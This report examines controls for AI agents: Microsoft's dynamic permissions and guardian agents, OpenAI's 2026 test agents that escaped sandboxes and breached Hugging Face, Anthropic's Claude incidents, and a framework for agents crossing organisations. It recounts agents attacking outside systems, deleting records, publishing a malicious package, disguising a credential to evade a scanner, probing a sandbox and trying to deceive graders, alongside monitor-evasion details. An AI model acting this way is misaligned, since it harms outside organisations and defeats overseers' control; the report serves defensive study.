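Under Dynamic Permissions, an agent starts with no standing access, according to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*. It receives the access an approved task needs until the task ends, and never more than its user has. The company can reduce or withdraw access as the work changes and require a person to approve more consequential actions. The design resembles the narrowed tokens in Dantuluri and Sundi's experiments.

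The preview is more limited than that description. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026), a technical architect who specialises in Entra, describes trying it in a test account on 17 November. Bradley found a switch for detecting and correcting excessive permissions across a chosen set of resources. Many types of resource were unsupported. One group that could hold administrative roles was marked "Not applicable", and some apps returned "Unable to check". Correcting excessive permissions is useful, but it differs from issuing the right ones at the start of each task. Bradley notes that the new page alone doesn't demonstrate the whole process.

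The preview also lets administrators list pairs of roles that one identity must not hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. They can upload up to 1,000 of these rules in a file. The rules would not stop one agent from misleading another, as when a hijacked drafter deceives the approver in the invoice task.

Someone also has to decide what each task needs. Nandakumara thinks companies put off setting limits because it's hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt useful work. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his view "that day rarely comes". Automating the decision could help, though Noyan's system was not yet accurate enough for real use. Help Net Security's account of the October announcement does not specify whether a person, a fixed rule or a model would decide what each task needs in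 Microsoft's system.

### Changing risk and Guardian Agents

An agent may read an attacker's text partway through a task, so Dynamic Agent Risk keeps updating its risk assessment while the agent works. The assessment covers how the agent is configured, what it can reach, how much harm it could do, and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or company intended. It also covers where data came from and how sensitive it is.

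Dynamic Conditional Access uses this assessment to restrict the agent. It can let the agent read data but not change it, limit its network connections, shorten the time it has access or require human approval. At the highest levels of risk, it can isolate or stop the agent. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but lets it continue to review them.

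Guardian Agents are AI agents that investigate why an agent's risk has changed, examine the evidence, and recommend or apply restrictions. Microsoft says they are needed because people can't review every warning in a company with thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026).

They belong to Project Perception, which Microsoft introduced in July to defend companies against outside attackers. Its red agents look for weaknesses, its blue agents investigate attacks and its green agents coordinate repairs. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes teams of blue and green agents as the guardians. Microsoft made the system, now called Perception, generally available in November with all three kinds of agent. Microsoft (2026) describes the blue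 and green agents' work as sorting alerts, investigating attacks and reducing exposure to them. So the release doesn't show that customers can already use Perception to supervise their own agents as the October announcement described.

### Planted instructions on an employee's laptop

Suppose an account manager asks an agent on her work laptop to read a document from a customer and update that customer's record. The document contains hidden instructions to collect every customer's contact details and upload them to an outside website. The table shows what Microsoft's controls would do in this case, based on Microsoft's descriptions of them. It assumes that all the controls, including those still in preview, are turned on and work as described.

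| Part | What it could detect | What it could stop | How the attack could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 registry | That this agent runs on the laptop, and who owns it | Nothing directly | The agent is of a type that discovery misses |
| Network filter | Known forms of planted text, and unapproved tool servers | The document's text, or a connection to such a server | The attacker rewords the text and uses an ordinary website |
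| Entra Agent ID | That the agent, not the employee, requested the records | All access by this agent, once someone revokes it | The agent uses the employee's own login |
| Dynamic Permissions | A request for records outside the task | Access to every customer except one | The task legitimately needs the full list |
| Execution container | A connection that company policy forbids | The upload | Policy allows the site, or the agent runs outside the container |
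| Dynamic Agent Risk and Conditional Access | Outside text, followed by sensitive data and an unrelated action | Further reading, network access or the whole agent | The upload finishes before the restriction takes effect |
| Guardian Agents | The likely cause, from the combined evidence | Further actions by the agent | The guardian misjudges the evidence or acts too late |

The network filter comes from Microsoft's wider Entra service, which added prompt injection protection and blocking of unapproved tool servers in a November 2025 preview, according to ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features*.

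Microsoft illustrates Dynamic Conditional Access with a restriction that blocks an agent's changes but still lets it read. This protects the company's records from tampering, but it would not stop this attacker, who wants copies of them. The agent needs only to read the records and send them to a server that the company doesn't control. The response therefore has to include a network restriction or stop the agent from reading the records.

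A guardian can prevent harm only if it detects the risk in time. If the laptop agent uploads the customer list in a single request, a risk assessment that changes a second later will come too late to stop the upload. The guardian can then only isolate the agent and help the security team work out which customers to notify.

The narrow permission and the container's network rules provide the strongest protection in this case because neither depends on detecting the attack. The permission would limit the loss to one customer's details, and the network rules would block the upload.

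### Authority outside the model

TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Abdo as saying that "we should not ask a model to be its own security authority". Controls on what a model can access and whether it keeps running have to be where the model can't bypass or alter them. Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, says that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. She adds that agents may collude even when no attacker has compromised them.

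Guardian Agents fit Abdo's principle in a narrow sense, since a guardian is separate from the agent it supervises. They are harder to reconcile with Gallot's argument. If no frontier model can be trusted, a company shouldn't rely on a guardian's model either, unless something else limits what the guardian can do. Microsoft addresses this by surrounding AI judgement with deterministic controls, which always give the same result for the same input.

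| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent has more authority than its user | Fixed rule |
| Whether one agent holds two incompatible roles | Fixed rule, from a list that people write |
| When a temporary permission expires | Fixed rule |
| Which actions need human approval | People set the conditions |
| Whether an action departs from the user's intent | Probably a model, since it requires interpretation |
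| Why an agent's risk rose, and how to respond | Guardian Agents, within company policy |
| Decisions with serious consequences | People, according to Microsoft |

Blocking is predictable once the system has assigned an agent a risk level, but that level may depend on a model's interpretation. A fixed rule that blocks every high-risk agent won't stop a dangerous one that the model has rated low risk.

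The published limits on Guardian Agents mostly concern their decisions. Security teams set the policies, and people approve critical actions. Help Net Security describes no technical limit on a guardian's access, such as a restricted account or a maximum number of agents it can stop at once. A guardian needs to examine evidence from many systems, so it could have much broader access than the agents it watches.

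A sensible limit would let a guardian remove access but never grant it. A mistaken guardian could then interrupt legitimate work, possibly a lot of it, but could not open the customer database to anyone. People would restore access after checking the evidence. They should also review any policy changes, because Microsoft says guardians use what they learn to strengthen policies. If a guardian could rewrite the fixed rules without approval, those rules would then depend on a model's judgement.

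Planted text could also mislead the guardian. It may have to read the customer's document, including the instructions that misled the laptop agent, to find out why the agent went wrong. Claude Code's classifier avoids this danger by not reading tool results. Arcjet's *AI agent security*, a page from a company that sells security tools for developers, describes a second model as "a second prompt-injection target" and reports that the research firm Gartner recommends running deterministic checks before asking a model. However, Microsoft uses its own line of cybersecurity models in Perception, according to Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026). A guardian may therefore make different mistakes from an agent that runs on another company's model, though nobody has shown how different.

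Checking labels attached to data could avoid some of these problems. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes labels that record whether data is trustworthy and who may read it. When an agent combines two documents, the result is labelled untrusted if either source is, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with company policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

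In the laptop case, a label on the customer list would allow only certain employees to read it. Any file the agent made from the list would inherit that restriction, so the software could refuse the upload without working out what the hidden text meant. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the software checks every route the agent could use to send data. Labelling could also slow down ordinary work. The update to the customer's record would be untrusted because it draws on an outside document, so a strict policy would send it to a person for approval. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent has the same difficulty with invoices from outside a company.

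### Outside evidence and other systems

Independent tests of Microsoft's system are hard to find. Bradley examined the settings of one part of it but did not simulate attacks or measure a miss rate. He expects very few companies to adopt Dynamic Permissions as it stands. Microsoft advertises that Gartner named it a leader among platforms for managing agents, but that is an analyst's ranking of products, not a security test.

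Microsoft's own figures don't measure how well these controls stop attacks. Microsoft says one of Perception's agents can now sort about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent reaches the right verdict, and most of the alerts may have nothing to do with AI agents. A useful test would run attacks like the one on the laptop and report how many succeeded against each control on its own, how much data leaked before the system reacted, and how often the system interrupted harmless work.

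Nvidia announced a competing system, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September. According to IT Brew, it combines agent monitoring, restricted workspaces and zero-trust access, in which software checks every request, even those from inside the company's network. These functions overlap with Microsoft's. Nvidia's platform is open source, which should make it easier for outsiders to inspect and test, whereas Microsoft sells its controls partly through its Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Microsoft's system may be more convenient for companies that already manage their employees' accounts in Entra.

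Companies can build some of the same protection from ordinary security tools. Aaron Beardslee, a threat research manager at the security company Securonix, runs his sub-agents under a user account and gives them specific access through an MCP server. His network rules let them contact only particular destinations through particular ports, the numbered channels programs use to communicate. These rules would block an upload to an attacker's website even if the agent wasn't listed in a registry or monitored by a guardian.

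## Agents that entered outside systems: OpenAI in 2026

The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 also had limited network access, but they got past the limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had planted instructions, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

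### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in software. The model proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. That isolation failed, and agents were able to message one another and reach outside systems.

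METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

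The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

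The two investigations give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but expected the automatic scorer to check how the flags had been obtained. On METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

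One agent took on much of the role of an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Reid and colleagues advise passing a stop signal from an orchestrator to its sub-agents. That would not have helped here, because OpenAI had started every agent separately, and stopping this one would have left the others running.

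METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents wrote and did. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and describe these AI readers as often unreliable, so the totals are estimates. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, so the account of what staff knew and did comes only from OpenAI.

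### Which layers gave warning

| Layer | Purpose | Did it hold? | Did it give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keep agents apart from one another and from other systems | No | None reported |
| Network limits | Keep agents off the internet | No, though they refused at least one attempt | None reported during the attack |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to suspicious activity | It could not block anything itself | Yes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
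| Human response | Judge the alerts and stop the test | No, staff stopped it only after the attack | One team had noticed the message board in May |

The first sign came around 26 May, about six weeks before the attack, when a team at OpenAI observed an agent using an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another.

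On 27 June, 14 days before the attack began, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Agents then overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it had found, cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had not established whether agents that had already broken in once would find other weaknesses, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

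OpenAI reports no alert during the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role through a 19 July alert about other activity, in which agents were breaking into its own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and both companies had found the same outside account in their evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role if the agents had left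 its own systems alone on 19 July.

Stopping the agents took several more days. OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. A complete shutdown requires knowing where every copy of a model is running, and Microsoft's registry is meant to give ordinary companies that information.

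According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The reference to hindsight fits the May sighting better than the 5 July compromise, because responders recognised the compromise at the time.

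### Intrusions that the owner did not know about

Another case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A hearing in October examined the case.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of those days to discover the access, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better searching of its records could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on how quickly OpenAI decided to notify the portal's owner.

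When an agent enters someone else's system, the evidence is split between the system's owner and the agent's developer. The owner's logs may record the connection and the account used, but not that it came from a test or training run at an AI company. The developer's logs contain the agent's commands, but someone at the developer has to check them for access to outside systems. Until the developer notifies the owner, the owner may not know to replace stolen passwords or check what the agent read. Some owners also delete their logs after a fixed period, so a late notice can arrive after those logs are gone.

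The Hugging Face case went much faster because both companies were investigating. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and replaced credentials, so the two companies could match their evidence within a day. Companies could share such evidence sooner if developers automatically recorded every outside system their agents contacted, flagged those the task did not require, and had a deadline for telling those systems' owners.

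Anthropic found similar incidents involving its Claude models only after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three cases in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a testing partner had left it open by mistake. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

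A developer can easily overlook these cases, as Anthropic's search for them shows. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

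The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company, objecting that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The discovery of the January case supports that criticism. Anthropic had kept the transcripts all along but says it generally reviewed only a sample of those from high-risk tests, after the tests finished.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

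Most checks on agents examine one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together defeat a control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, involving a model that could work on a problem for hours or days. During limited use by OpenAI staff, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it, and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

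In another case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The public instructions for the task were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the upload, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up. A sandbox that withstands a few attempts may therefore still fail against a more persistent model.

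OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session. The user then inspects the record and decides whether to continue. The monitor assesses what the sequence is leading to, whereas Muruaga's check looks for combinations that someone has forbidden in advance.

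OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some of other employees' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

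OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. That statement concerned limited use by staff. The attack on Hugging Face took place in test runs during the same period, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its monitoring had concentrated on staff's coding agents.

A monitor that reads one agent's sequence would also have had trouble with the message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on a public page and posted them on the board for other agents to use. A monitor that read each record separately might see only that one agent collected credentials and another signed in with a valid one. Pandey and Jain's models also struggled with separate records. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an alert.

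### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Before acting, these models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. After the July attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of this text to training and test runs of its most advanced models, aiming to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitor checks the reasoning and actions for deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the system uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, followed by automated investigators.

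OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and it pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

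A total response time of one hour would have been short enough to interrupt the spread through Hugging Face's servers, which took almost 13 hours, but too long to stop an individual upload. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier for the company's tests that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This saves time, but a false alarm can end a legitimate task, which matters less in a test than in a customer's work.

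OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar attack. An extra day's warning also helps only if people act on it, and in June they already had two weeks in which to act. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the better monitor.

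Agents' reasoning is useful evidence because it often shows openly what they are doing. In OpenAI's review, the reasoning explicitly described attempts to deceive the automatic graders, including by altering the records of the agents' own runs. OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. METR, however, reports that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. The two findings may refer to different records. If they don't, a monitor could read a false account of what an agent did.

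An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any tampering. Anthropic ran several of its newer safeguards on its three main incidents. One monitor that reads reasoning after the event caught two but missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Claude Code's classifier, which does not read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. The new real-time monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents.

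In July, Anthropic made the same mistake as the monitor by describing the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that the internet was a simulation. It later edited Mythos 5's transcript to change the evidence that the systems were real, and reran the model from the edited point. Clearer evidence barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. A monitor should therefore check a model's stated reasons against independent facts, such as whether the server it is contacting is on the public internet.

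### What ordinary safeguards might have prevented

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made the July attack much less likely. In early experiments, the instructions and software it ships with Codex cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex's Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

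This is encouraging for people who use the products, but running this many agents leaves little room for error. Cutting the 700 attackers by 99% would still have left seven, and one agent was enough to find the credentials that others used. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way.

Both companies also connect the behaviour to training. OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this probing increased during one of the training runs used to produce the main model. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several released models. Because Anthropic deliberately used flawed environments, the experiment shows that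 such training can cause the behaviour, but not that it caused any particular incident.

Part of the remedy is to give agents tasks they can finish. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution and to have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test starts. Prompts must also tell the model not to use the internet, because a statement that it has no access may be false, as it was in all four incidents.

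### Pauses, new security rules and safety cases

After July, OpenAI tightened its research environments with several layers of protection, on the assumption that any single layer may fail. It bars high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a controlled store of web pages for particular jobs. The agents run in virtual machines (software that imitates separate computers) behind two independent sets of network limits. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and tools that let responders stop every test of a given type at once.

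While it made these changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause began in August and lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work.

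The changes did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It then had teams of agents attack the strengthened environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the boundaries meant to separate them, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

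OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This did not rule out an escape, so OpenAI was relying on its monitors to detect one and on people to act on the alert, which they had not done in June.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter condition, that a training run would need a safety case to continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and rail have long prepared them.

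Such a requirement would have changed the decision on 7 July, if OpenAI had applied it to tests as well as training. Staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests. A safety case would have required them to explain, before restarting, why agents that had just taken over an internal service could not do so again by another route. An honest answer would probably have delayed the restart. But before July, a safety case might have rested on the claim that the agents had no direct internet connection, which was true but turned out not to matter. People have to test the assumptions in a safety case, and the developer has a commercial interest in accepting them.

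Outside checks have so far been partial. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with them.

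## Agents that cross organisational boundaries: the Gradient Institute framework

OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. Agents also meet across organisational boundaries in ordinary business, such as when an insurer's agent deals with a repairer's agent. No single company can then inspect or stop every agent involved. The framework by Reid and colleagues, published on 10 August 2026, describes what can go wrong in such cases and who can prevent it. The framework is the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*.

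### Three tiers of shared governance

The framework sorts systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | A claims agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation knows each agent directly | Works with colleagues' agents inside the insurer |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement, or one party that sets the terms | The agreement binds everyone who takes part | Deals with a repairer's agent |
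| Open environment | No central authority | Verification, where it is possible | Deals with an unknown customer's agent |

A system's tier depends on where a company deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. The system can move to another tier without the company noticing. For example, if an insurer builds a claims page for people and a customer lets OpenClaw fill it in, the system now includes an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. A separate page for agents would not solve this, because an agent can still use the page meant for people. CAPTCHAs are becoming less effective against capable agents.

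### Risk factors, failures and controls

A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, such as agents passing each other free text. Many systems with risk factors work well. A failure mode is a specific way a system goes wrong. The framework matches each failure mode with four kinds of control.

| Kind of control | Purpose | Example in a claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Remove a risk factor, or keep it from causing a failure | Refuse to pass on a claim without an accident date |
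| Recovery | Detect a failure and limit the harm | Hold payments for a day so that staff can cancel them |
| Assurance | Check that the other controls work | Send through a test claim with a wrong date |
| Foundational | Supply what the other controls need | Give each agent an identity and log its actions |

Without identities and logs, staff may not know which payments to cancel or which agent to stop.

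### Inside one insurer

Suppose a driver upgrades her policy on 10 June and two days later reports an accident that happened on 3 June. The insurer's triage agent reads her documents and writes a summary for the assessment agent, but leaves out the date of the accident. The assessment agent assumes the accident happened on the day she reported it, applies the new policy and approves a $3,200 repair for which the old policy would have paid nothing.

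To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. Their example, for a claims agent, has fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. An empty date field would stop the claim until the triage agent supplied the date.

The form cannot detect a wrong date, though, because every field is still complete if the triage agent enters 12 June. A further check has to compare the final decision with the driver's documents. A log of what each agent received and inferred would help staff trace where the wrong date came from.

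The insurer can apply all these controls itself because it governs every agent. It also needs to test the agents together, since agents that each pass a test alone might still fail as a group. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. They also cite a study by Barrak in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The insurer should therefore check the triage agent's work before the other agents build on it.

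### The repairer's agent

Suppose nobody catches the wrong date before the insurer's agent sends a repairer's agent a form with the claim number, the amount and the status "authorised". The insurer uses that word once it has confirmed cover, before a manager gives final approval. The repairer's agent treats it as an order to start work and buys the parts. The manager then notices the date and rejects the claim. Both agents used the form correctly, but a structured handoff alone did not prevent the purchase because the two organisations gave "authorised" different meanings.

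The insurer can take some precautions alone. It can require a person to approve any message that could commit it to a large payment, and make its agent recheck its authority immediately before committing. In an example from the framework, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. A credential that expired before the deal closed would have forced a second check.

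None of this changes how the repairer's agent interprets "authorised". The two companies have to agree on a definition, test their agents together and decide how to settle disputes. If they use a shared platform, its operator can make both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes binding, which would show that one expects work to start and the other doesn't. The operator can also impose a waiting period in which either company can cancel, though honest customers would wait longer for their cars. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), guidance from Australia's National AI Centre, likewise advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents start dealing with each other.

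Participants may have no reason to adopt some controls voluntarily. If several repairers' agents compete for the insurer's jobs, each may learn that rivals match its price cuts and follow its price rises. Quotes can then rise without the agents exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by about 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, though these were not language models. The repairers would profit from higher quotes, so the shared agreement has to make monitoring compulsory. The platform's operator can compare quotes from all the repairers and suspend agents whose prices move together, but it would first have to rule out an innocent cause, such as more expensive parts.

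### Tracing a failure across two companies

If the repairer asks the insurer to pay for the parts, the companies have to establish what happened. As in the Medicare case, each holds only part of the evidence. The framework recommends a shared identity system that links every agent to an accountable organisation, and a common log in which any later change can be detected. Each company would also sign its own records, which proves that the company vouched for them but not that they are true.

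Even complete records may not show who was at fault. The insurer's agent and the repairer's agent each correctly followed their own company's definition of "authorised". Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm results from several reasonable actions, none of them decisive. More logging won't resolve this, so the companies should decide in advance who pays for such losses.

Shared accounts inside one company can also obscure who is responsible for an agent's actions, so each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it.

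The law may not settle the matter quickly either. According to IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, the Governance Institute of Australia says in a white paper that organisations remain responsible for what their AI systems do, but that Australian courts have not yet tested liability for agents' actions.

### An unknown customer's agent

Suppose an agent files a claim through the insurer's public website and asks for $3,200 to go to a repairer the insurer has never used. The insurer's agent looks the repairer up in a public reputation service and finds 40 good reviews, each apparently from a different customer's agent. But one person controls all 40 agents and the repairer's agent, and none of the reviewed repairs took place. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate parties.

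The reputation service could defeat the attack if every agent's identity were linked to a verified person, because it could then count the 40 reviews as one. It could also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. But the insurer doesn't run the reputation service or the identity system that service would need, and nobody can force every agent on the internet to register. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but a service that treats each agent as an independent reviewer is easy to deceive. Security researchers traced the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues.

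Reid and colleagues give a company two options in an open environment. One is to restrict its agent so tightly that a dishonest counterparty gains little. For example, the insurer's agent might only extract information from documents, while a fixed rule allows payments only to repairers that staff have vetted. The 40 reviews would then have no effect, but an honest customer using an unvetted garage would have to wait for staff to check it.

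Alternatively, the company can give its agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. This requires public services for checking agents' identities and reputations, and these services are mostly immature. Technical standards for agents' credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free security certificates automatically. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because no central provider can alert everyone who might rely on it.

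Payments are further along. Since January 2026, a Mastercard service in Australia has let merchants and banks recognise when an agent rather than the cardholder makes a purchase. This would help identify who is paying or receiving money, but the insurer could not use it to check whether a car was damaged. For now, the insurer is better off restricting its own agent, because it can do so without waiting for anyone else.

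### Why copies fail together

An insurer with 200 human assessors can expect them to misread a difficult policy clause in different ways, and their disagreements may alert a manager. If it instead runs 200 copies of one agent, with the same model and instructions, they may all misread the clause in the same way. Every affected customer then gets the same wrong decision, with no disagreements to alert the manager.

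Having copies vote does not solve the problem. If three assessors each make the wrong decision on 10% of claims, the majority is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when all three make the same errors. Discussion can make matters worse, because language models tend to move towards the apparent consensus even when it is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and hiding each agent's first answer from the others.

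Different models can still share a mistake once it enters their records. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file named after it, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list had existed. Four agents each searched for more than eight hours over four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label recording the file's creator and source could have exposed the mistake much earlier.

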